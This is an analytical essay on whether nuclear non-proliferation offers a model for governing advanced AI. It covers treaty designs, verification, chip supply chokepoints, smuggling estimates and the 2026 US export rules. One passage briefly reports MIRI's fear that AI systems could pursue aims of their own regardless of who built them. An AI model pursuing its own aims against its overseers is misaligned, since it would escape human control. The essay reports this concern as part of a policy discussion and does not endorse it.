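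Fearon's reply is better because it holds even if superintelligence arrives. To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy all of its enemy's weapons in one attack or build a near-perfect defence. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores all at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that it could not rehearse, and the enemy could add decoys. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs into the other country, as traffickers do with drugs. Fearon thinks only something like mass mind control would overcome these obstacles. He also thinks useful policy discussion is impossible if people may credit AI with any power they can imagine.

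That argument applies only to states that already have nuclear weapons. Fearon also says nothing definite about AI systems that pursue aims of their own. This is MIRI's main fear, and it would be an all-or-nothing event no matter who had built the system. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that leaders' beliefs about AI could lead to a preventive attack even if those beliefs were wrong.

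Some formal models of the AI race assume that it has only one prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, gives the second country to reach human-level AI a payoff of roughly zero. Its results therefore cannot count as evidence for that assumption.

The possibility of an all-or-nothing prize is supporters' best reason for a treaty, but such a prize would also make the treaty harder to keep, because it would be each member's strongest motive to break it. Vaynman and Volpe think leading states can cooperate on AI only if being first brings no overwhelming advantage and nobody can hold a secret lead for long. Otherwise the temptation to cheat is too great.

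Events in 2026 have so far fit the gradual picture better, though the steps have been large. The US government temporarily banned Claude Fable, a model made by the American developer Anthropic, for fear that hackers and terrorists would use it. Anthropic also chose not to release another model, Mythos, to the public. The ban shows that a single model can be capable enough to alarm a government. But no country has turned such a lead into lasting dominance, and the lead may be short. Alexander, writing that summer, expected models that anyone can download to match both Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

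All this evidence comes from weaker systems, so it does not settle what superintelligence would do. An ability that improves smoothly can still shift power suddenly once it exceeds what a rival's defences can withstand. A six-month lead is also a bigger advantage when the leader is improving faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) still leaves open whether superintelligence might develop slowly enough for societies to adapt or might make one state more powerful than all the others.

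### Standards bodies and sector rules

Ian Stewart, a specialist in non-proliferation, doubts that governments are ready for a nuclear-style system. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023), Stewart argues from the history of nuclear safeguards, which grew in response to crises, that states must agree that a danger is real and what it consists of before they will act together. Everyone could see what a nuclear weapon had done to Hiroshima, but in 2023 nobody had established how AI would cause a comparable disaster. Röhrlich thinks this history is slightly oversimplified, because governments took more than a decade after the war to create the first international nuclear authority, and several of the people involved believed that they could not stop the bomb from spreading.

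Horowitz and Kahn would build on institutions that already manage widely available technologies. Their models include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, two UN agencies through which governments agree common rules for aircraft and communications, which national authorities then apply. Existing regulators of products, bank loans or weapons testing would each set standards for the use of AI in their own field. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the London institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) also favour the telecommunications model, because governments revise its radio regulations at regular conferences and could keep up with a fast-moving technology. They would add staged releases with audits and risk assessments, much as the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medicines, and an international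 scientific panel like the one on climate change.

Other critics would limit what states do with AI. Klyman and Piliero cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres by their navies without limiting the ships. A similar agreement could require countries to give notice of large training runs. Toner wants governments to use the months or years before a dangerous ability becomes cheap to prepare for it, for example by stockpiling protective equipment or helping power companies secure their networks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree, arguing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that non-proliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society.

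These measures would probably work better than a chip treaty against faulty medical software or fraud, and governments could start on them without waiting for a Chinese-American agreement. They are much less suited to stopping a state from secretly building something forbidden. Airlines follow common standards because they want to land in other countries, and broadcasters keep to their frequencies because interference would hurt them too. A government that believed superintelligence would let it dominate its rivals would have no such reason to comply. Aviation regulators have also learned a great deal from crashes, but nobody has experience of adapting to machines more capable than people. For that reason Toner, who favours adaptation as the answer to terrorists and hackers, is much less hopeful that it would work against such machines.

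## The case for borrowing parts of the nuclear system

Some researchers think governments can learn from the nuclear record without treating chips like uranium. They would draw lessons even where AI is quite different, provided that whoever draws a lesson says which part of the record it comes from. Miles Brundage, for instance, would borrow two things from the IAEA. The first is access to the largest data centres, so that inspectors could check that no chips had gone missing and that nobody had carried model weights out on a memory stick. The second is credibility, which would depend on expertise, a very international staff and a reputation for sticking to the facts. Brundage doesn't expect either to settle a dispute. In 2025, Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about it.

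### What researchers take from the nuclear record

The peace researcher Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that mentioned both AI and terms such as "arms control" or "IAEA", then followed up their reference lists. Hatz included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI, discussed a nuclear case or theory in some depth, and made recommendations. These criteria favour people who found something useful in the nuclear record, since a critic's dismissal of a few pages would probably not qualify. The review is therefore better evidence of how people use the comparison than of whether they should use it.

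Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. Some cover the early years of nuclear technology. Toby Ord, for example, found that Soviet spies had penetrated the American bomb project, and concluded that AI developers should not delay safety research in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it later. Others cover strategy between rival states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, for example, call the threat of mutual sabotage "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. A third group covers the design of international institutions and treaties. The rest cover safety rules within one country and are fairly optimistic. They propose copying the regulation of nuclear power stations, including accident reports, insurance arrangements and the requirement that operators prove a plant is safe enough.

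Across these areas, Hatz finds that people use the comparison for several purposes that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. They draw concepts from it, such as deterrence, and warnings about failed policies. They also use it to discuss ambitious ideas without sounding absurd, because senior officials seriously considered handing nuclear technology to an international body between 1944 and 1951. Hatz thinks critics who list the differences between the two technologies overlook these uses.

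This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives little support to any particular institution, because a warning only rules options out. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, partly because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. AI negotiators can learn from this not to offer a rival a deal that keeps it permanently behind, but they could follow that advice with an arms treaty, common technical standards or no agreement at all. A warning also depends on some similarity between the two cases. Ord's applies only if AI companies leak secrets about as badly as the bomb project did. Hatz also counts it as a useful lesson when researchers discover that a nuclear policy would not work for AI, but they then agree with the critics about that policy.

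Anyone who proposes a nuclear-style institution for AI therefore has to show that AI meets the conditions on which the nuclear version depended. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) argues that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that threatens serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that officials can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer would use the rules on genetic engineering as a model instead. A system could move from the first group to the second as it became cheaper.

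### Three nuclear models

Proposals for AI often mix three nuclear models that limit different countries. For example, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and START as precedents. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricts countries without nuclear weapons, while START restricted the two countries with the most.

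The oldest model is international ownership. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which became the basis of the Baruch Plan, proposed that an international authority control all uranium and thorium, including the mines, and do the dangerous work itself. The report saw "no prospect of security" in leaving that work to national governments under international inspection, and expected endless arguments about whether a given plant was peaceful. If only the authority may run such plants, any other plant is a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

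Some people have suggested a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. This would amount to international ownership only if nobody else could do the same work, and CERN has no such monopoly over physics. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe a stricter version where a single international body would control the chips needed to train the most powerful systems. Inspectors would not have to examine what each country was training, because no country would have enough chips to train such a system. But a state that gained control of the body would be enormously powerful. They suggest, as one remedy, putting its computers where any major power could threaten to bomb them.

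The plan by Hendrycks and his co-authors to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty's model of non-proliferation under inspection. So does Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which member countries would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from non-members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) combines a non-proliferation treaty, an international agency to monitor national rules, and a project led by the United States and its allies to develop advanced AI. That project would not be internationally owned, because one bloc would run it.

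The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI is mainly an arms limitation agreement between rivals, since its cap on training would bind both the United States and China. Its ban on selling chips to outsiders is a non-proliferation measure.

The phrase "IAEA for AI" obscures this distinction. The IAEA does its most intrusive work in countries without nuclear weapons, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that great powers have not accepted anything similar. OpenAI's founders proposed applying the agency's methods to the projects closest to superintelligence, which are mostly in the United States and China. Those two countries would therefore have to agree to inspection of their own most advanced work, as they would in an arms limitation treaty.

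Emery-Xu and colleagues list arms control treaties since 1868 and find no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that they could not replace with another. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the obvious candidate, but British analysts thought biological weapons would add almost nothing to a deterrent that already included hydrogen bombs. The convention also had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. In the same year, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, but these would not have worked well enough to change the strategic balance. The United States withdrew from that agreement once the technology began to look viable.

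Washington and Moscow admitted each other's inspectors under both START I and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, so Emery-Xu and colleagues go too far when they add that major powers have been unwilling to allow invasive monitoring. The treaties do fit the narrower claim, because both sides kept plenty of other nuclear weapons. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive lead would have no substitute for it.

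### NPT+

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider non-proliferation the most feasible model for AI because it is the only multilateral model with a strong precedent. Under their version, which they call "NPT+", the few leading countries would stop the most advanced AI from spreading to others and agree on norms for their own use of it. They would also compensate the countries they excluded, for example by letting them use powerful models over the internet without giving them the model weights.

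Great powers would like this arrangement because it preserves their lead. Inspections could also be less intrusive than under a cap on training, since officials would mostly track goods that cross borders and could leave the leading countries' own data centres alone. A single failure would also do less damage because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues observe, the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first.

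Such arrangements tend to weaken with time. Excluded countries resent the economic cost, and companies in the leading countries want to sell to them. After the Cold War, Western governments replaced their strict joint controls on exports to the communist bloc with a looser arrangement. Leading powers are also tempted to overlook violations by their friends. To a large extent, ordinary businesses already need the same chips as dangerous AI projects, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think this kind of overlap would make an agreement to restrict those chips difficult or impossible to construct.

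NPT+ would also do little about dangers that the leading countries create themselves. It could still be enough if those dangers levelled off, perhaps because researchers had learned to make one class of AI systems safe and more advanced systems offered only a modest gain. Something similar happened with nuclear weapons. Once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, an extra warhead was worth little, and they could agree to have fewer. If each advance in AI instead remains valuable enough to justify a serious risk, having fewer competitors may only postpone disaster.

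### A field led by two states

The United States and China lead in AI, much as the United States and the Soviet Union once led in nuclear weapons, and the nuclear case shows that bitter rivals can cooperate to keep other countries from acquiring a technology. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that the American defence secretary Robert McNamara forecast that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973, with many others to follow as it became cheaper. The superpowers formed what the article calls a "tacit partnership" to prevent this, began serious talks in Geneva in 1965 and had a treaty by 1968.

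According to Hatz's summary of *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in limiting the spread of the bomb. When the United States proposed international control in 1946, it was the only country with the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" would mean and why restraint would benefit them all.

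This is one case, and the superpowers became vulnerable to each other in the same years that they began to fear many new nuclear states, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. It is also unclear what the equivalent vulnerability would be for AI. The United States and China can already devastate each other with nuclear weapons, and this has not produced an AI treaty. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage would serve as the equivalent. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that nuclear vulnerability comes mostly from physics, because missile defence is difficult and a few warheads do terrible damage. The American AI industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs to several private companies, so Mueller thinks it would be hard to make it vulnerable enough to reassure a rival, even if Washington wanted to.

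MIRI hopes that the US and Chinese governments will both come to see superintelligence itself as a threat to them. In 2025 they were far from a shared view. According to the think tank NIPP, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February that he had not come to talk about AI safety. In July China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

Non-proliferation therefore suits a field with two leaders if the aim is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and smaller states. If the aim is to stop the leaders themselves from building something dangerous, they would need arms limitation or international ownership, and ownership would require each to give up much more. In a January 2026 brief, the Quincy Institute argues that nuclear cooperation of this kind has fallen apart in recent years, although all three of the largest nuclear powers would still benefit from it.

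Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, propose a more modest "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Companies might join to keep their access to profitable markets. Members would make military AI recognisable by giving it separate hardware, watermarks or special safety procedures, which would make limits on military systems easier to check. However, a superintelligence trained in a civilian data centre might not fall under the rules.

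### What nuclear-security specialists recommend

Rivals have sometimes cooperated on safety without limiting their weapons. Hatz describes research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on American efforts to share nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Companies trying to share methods for securing advanced AI might face the same difficulty.

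Nuclear specialists can also help with AI without treating it like uranium. In 2025 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held two online meetings between nuclear-security experts and AI developers, funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Case Lackner and Kara (2025) drew on these meetings in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* to examine how AI might help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear plant. A terrorist group that had the material might be able to build a crude bomb using public information. An AI system that helped a group break into a uranium store would therefore be much more dangerous than one that explained bomb design, which would be of limited use without the uranium.

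The experts thought AI would help attackers most in choosing a target and planning the attack. A model could combine licence applications, environmental studies, court records and satellite images to infer a site's layout and weak points, and perhaps fill in passages that officials had blacked out. Some pointed out that older software can also search large document collections, so it was unclear how much the newest models added.

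Case Lackner and Kara conclude that the nuclear sector will have to do most of the work, since attackers can easily remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download. They make two recommendations, neither of which requires a new treaty or agency. The first is that AI developers and nuclear-security specialists hold regular, informal meetings where they can exchange sensitive information without being quoted. The second is that governments and plant operators stop relying on fixed checklists and plan for attackers who use AI to write convincing phishing emails, recruit insiders or pose as trusted suppliers.

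## Whether the supply of chips can be restricted like the supply of enriched uranium

Supply controls work only if a customer whom the suppliers refuse can't get the product another way. Far fewer companies make the best AI chips than make centrifuge parts, and a chip factory is much harder to copy than a centrifuge. Many chips have still got past American controls, which target China, the country best able to replace what it can't buy.

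### The scarce step in each supply chain

Uranium is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin, so the bottleneck is enrichment. To build its own enrichment plant, a country needs centrifuges with light, strong rotors, good bearings and electronics that can drive a motor at very high speed. Many of these parts have other industrial uses, which helps explain why so many companies make them. Sastry and colleagues cited 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled dual-use item, compared with a single company at some steps of chip-making.

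The raw material for chips is no scarcer than uranium, but the supply chain narrows at four later steps: the machines that print circuits, the factories that use them, specialized memory, and chip design. Controls would work much better at some of these steps than at others.

Lithography machines print circuits with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Only ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and developing them took decades and billions of dollars. ASML doesn't ship these to China, but it still sells China some older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. A factory can print finer patterns with these by exposing the same layer several times, though the work is slower and spoils more chips. Chinese attempts to build rival machines have gone slowly. The investment commentator Heffernan writes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*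 that nobody has put into service even the fairly basic machine that a Shanghai company announced in 2023. The research group Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to produce its own advanced machines before 2030.

The factories are nearly as concentrated. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 per cent of the market for making other companies' chips at scales of 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use the older machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Heffernan cites a September 2026 estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that 26 per cent of the chips SMIC makes at this scale work, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC.

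An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia alone will use 52 per cent of the world's output in 2026. Memory currently limits Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, more than anything else. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before an American ban took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Of the about 1.5 million AI chips that Huawei will probably make in 2026, about 240,000 will have Chinese HBM and half will have a slower kind of memory.

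Design is the weakest of these chokepoints, which are steps with so few suppliers that controlling them means controlling the product. Nvidia dominates the market, but a design is information, and Huawei, Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba all design AI chips. These companies find Nvidia's software harder to match than its circuits. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

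A government wanting to restrict chips for many years would therefore do best to concentrate on lithography. Restricting memory hurts China sooner, but the effect should fade. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, counting only memory made by Chinese companies in Huawei's supply.

### How enrichment technology spread anyway

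In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan, which used them to build the plant that made HEU for its bombs. From the late 1980s his network sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It ordered parts from workshops in several countries and shipped them through Dubai. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship that was carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya. The factory's owners said they hadn't known what the parts were for.

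The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that many states could build simple centrifuges without a supplier like Khan, using ordinary workshops and a small team of engineers. The basic design dates from the early 1950s, when the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe and other prisoners of war developed it in the Soviet Union. Zippe later rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia in about two years. Export controls can do little to stop a country from making a device with materials it already has. If Kemp is right, few states have the bomb mainly because few have wanted it enough to accept the political consequences.

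Kemp's argument may make enrichment sound too easy. Libya bought designs and parts for thousands of centrifuges and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in December 2003. Controls can also delay a country by years even if they eventually fail, and its government may change its mind in that time. But if Kemp is even partly right, supporters of a chip treaty can't treat the small number of nuclear states as proof that supply controls work. Alliances, threats and the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty also helped keep that number small, and they wouldn't automatically accompany a chip control.

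New methods may also bypass the scarce step. *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* (Acton, 2016) describes how an American company abandoned the country's programme to enrich uranium with lasers in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion of spending. General Electric then acquired the rights to an Australian version, and its joint venture with Hitachi claimed that a laser plant would be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less energy. Both qualities would also make a secret plant easier to hide. Acton judged that nuclear controls had been remarkably successful but were under growing strain.

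### Why a chip factory is harder to copy

Someone who wants a bomb can make do with bad centrifuges, because they produce HEU just as good as better machines do, only more slowly. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU), and the HEU for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 of them. An early Pakistani centrifuge supplied about one SWU a year, while a good modern machine supplies dozens. Five thousand of the old machines could make enough HEU for a bomb every year, and a country with only a thousand could make enough in five years.

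Chip-making is much less forgiving than uranium enrichment. A single speck or a slightly misplaced layer can ruin a chip with billions of transistors, and a factory has to get hundreds of consecutive steps right. A country that wanted to copy ASML's EUV machines would also have to copy the work of ASML's suppliers, such as the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. No small team has reproduced an EUV machine from memory in two years, and China has been trying to build one for much longer with the resources of a superpower.

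Developers can compensate for weaker chips by using more of them, as an enrichment plant can with weaker centrifuges. Huawei does this, and plans to sell systems that link 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard unit. But centrifuges only pass gas to their neighbours, while chips in training constantly exchange results. A bigger system therefore spends more of its time waiting, uses more power and breaks down more often. Epoch AI considers these large systems the area where Huawei competes best, but doubts that they make up for its weaker chips.

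Physics sets the amount of HEU a state needs for a bomb, regardless of how much its neighbours have. But a company that wants the most capable AI system needs more compute every year because its rivals keep adding to theirs. This supports Toner's distinction between controls that limit who keeps up with the leaders, which can work, and controls on a fixed level of ability, which weaken over time.

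Almost every country's access to advanced AI chips is easier to restrict than its access to uranium enrichment. A state such as Libya could hope to buy what it needed for a crude centrifuge plant, but not to make an advanced AI chip. China is a partial exception. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC already makes fairly advanced chips without EUV machines, so ASML's monopoly on those machines slows China's progress but doesn't stop it.

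### How many chips get through

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have found many ways around the restrictions. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two things that help them in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). American companies design most of the chips, but factories abroad make them, so American officials have few chances to stop a shipment. A chip may also pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a customer, and any of them can divert it.

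Tavenner reports one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the peak computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, and a newer chip can count as two or three. The two estimates may therefore describe much the same trade, and the gap between them doesn't show that they disagree.

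Both depend on guesses about smuggling that nobody has detected. Researchers start with criminal indictments and press investigations, which by Epoch AI's count cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then use a statistical model to estimate how much went undetected. Feldgoise points out that it makes a great difference whether 50 or 90 per cent of the trade is hidden, and the known cases aren't enough to determine which.

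Other evidence suggests that the hidden part is substantial. For a paper on chip smuggling in 2024, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist called these data patchy and probably unreliable. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled that year, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). Customs records also suggest hidden trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, as Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes. Innocent discrepancies between two countries' customs figures are common but seldom this large.

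If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of all the compute in China. A nuclear control that let through a third of a country's HEU would be a failure, since even 25 kilograms is too much. A chip control can still work despite much larger leaks if its aim is to keep China behind. But a leak of this size would defeat a control meant to ensure that nobody outside a treaty had, say, 50,000 chips in one place.

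Smugglers have also brought in parts. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, so a Chinese-branded chip could still come largely from the restricted supply chain.

### What China makes for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, roughly four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Nvidia's output would be 23 million and Huawei's 880,000, less than 4 per cent as much. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, Huawei's output would be only 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

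Epoch AI calculated these figures from how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that memory would supply. The comparison uses the makers' advertised speeds. This probably overstates Huawei's relative performance, because its software leaves more of that speed unused, although its chips do better on some work that depends mainly on memory.

The forecasts are slightly less certain, but they have a wide margin for error. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI also tried assumptions that favour China. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. If Chinese memory production grew eighteenfold by the end of 2030, Huawei could make 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia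 is likely to make in 2028.

A study of one large site provides a separate check on these estimates. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite photographs to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units to estimate how much computing equipment each building could support, since AI chips give off a lot of heat. They excluded one group of buildings that had too few cooling towers. Blurred colours on the fans in some images showed that they were turning, which is good evidence that a building is in use. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

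The estimate for Horinger was 81,000 H100-equivalents in three working buildings, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The interval gives a range of 3 to 12 per cent, if the figure for Colossus 2 is taken as exact. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

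This suggests that export controls have kept China well behind, but not that they have kept it out. Horinger, which uses only Huawei's own chips, has about four times the capacity of Amazon's 20,000-chip cluster of early 2024. If its chips shared the work perfectly, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's order, in about two weeks.

### One country's rules

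Until November 2026, American export rules applied mostly to physical chips. A supplier needed a licence to send advanced chips to China and, from November 2023, to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A later rule change made the second requirement unclear, and officials confirmed it in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

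Renting makes chips harder to restrict than enriched uranium, because someone who rents them never has to bring anything through customs. A power company can pay a foreign plant to enrich its uranium, but it then has to take delivery of a heavy, radioactive product that officials can weigh and measure.

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, released an interim rule on remote access. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will give a restricted company more than a set amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its parent company is headquartered in China or any of about twenty other places, most of them under a US arms embargo.

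BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's top speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold is low enough to affect many customers who are far from training a leading model, since a cluster of 750 H100s would need more than four years for a run of 10^26 operations.

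BIS tried to close the obvious loopholes. It adds together the capacity of linked data centres, so a customer can't stay below the threshold by splitting work between sites. The rule also covers a middleman who trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre that bought its chips lawfully needs authorisation if it later starts serving a restricted company on this scale, and one that already does so has 90 days to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had called for such checks, arguing that the American government couldn't otherwise know how China was using compute.

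The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report regularly. For other companies, officials will consider how strong the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Officials may also respond with import restrictions if a country tolerates evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, so other governments have begun to build part of the reporting system that a treaty would need.

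Chip export controls are still one government's policy, which it can change whenever it likes. BIS issued the November rule without the usual notice and consultation, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule also formally withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had divided the world into tiers of chip buyers and was never enforced. Between the two rules, the US government loosened its policy towards China. Since January 2026, officials have considered applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, subject to conditions that include testing in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A single US policy decision could give China more computing power than all recorded smuggling. CFR's *China's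 AI Chip Deficit* calculates that sales of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

Reuters reported in March that the American security conditions had held up shipments of the chips and might deter China from buying them at all (*US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, The Indian Express). Two Reuters sources cited by Heffernan said Chinese regulators have also told new data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese chips. Such requirements help Huawei improve.

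The Nuclear Suppliers Group can't bind its members, but they share one control list, so a buyer can't simply turn to another supplier, and one government can't rewrite the list to win a trade dispute. American allies have some reason to worry that the United States could use its chip controls for that purpose. The same Reuters report described draft rules that would require foreign countries to invest in American data centres, or give security guarantees, before they could import 200,000 chips or more. Saif Khan, who worked on national security in the Biden administration, said the breadth of the draft raised concerns that officials wanted bargaining power over allies.

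A nuclear buyer can also usually qualify by accepting safeguards. American chip policy gives Chinese companies no way to qualify by accepting inspections. It doesn't limit how many chips American companies own either, and no foreign inspector checks how they use them. The controls may keep the United States ahead, but they offer China nothing in return for restraint.

The record of these controls is therefore an uncertain guide to how well a treaty would work. Smuggling into China has flourished partly because the Chinese government doesn't want to stop it. Under a treaty that also bound the United States, China would have promised to help, and smuggling would be much harder if Chinese officials honestly enforced the rules at ports and data centres. But if China decided to cheat, the same officials could protect the smugglers, and the treaty would also need a way to monitor China's own factories,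 which American licences don't cover.

### Uranium keeps and chips age

HEU lasts almost indefinitely. U-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, and although the metal can corrode, a workshop can clean and recast it. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of HEU from Soviet warheads and sold it as fuel for American power stations. If a thief had stolen 50 kilograms of that HEU in 1993, before it was diluted, it would be as dangerous today as it was then.

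Chips have much shorter useful lives than enriched uranium. They run hot for months at a time and some fail, and large data-centre companies usually write their servers off over about five or six years. Newer chips often outperform them well before they break. Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, has about 2.5 times the computing speed of an H100. Data centres are growing even faster. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a hidden stock of chips matching the largest data centre's capacity would equal only an eighth of the largest one's 21 months later.

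The short useful life of chips is very helpful to a government trying to stay ahead of a rival. A failure of control does less lasting harm, because smuggled chips lose their importance within a few years. Buyers also need new supplies regularly. China's enormous stockpile of foreign memory chips, for example, will have lasted about two years.

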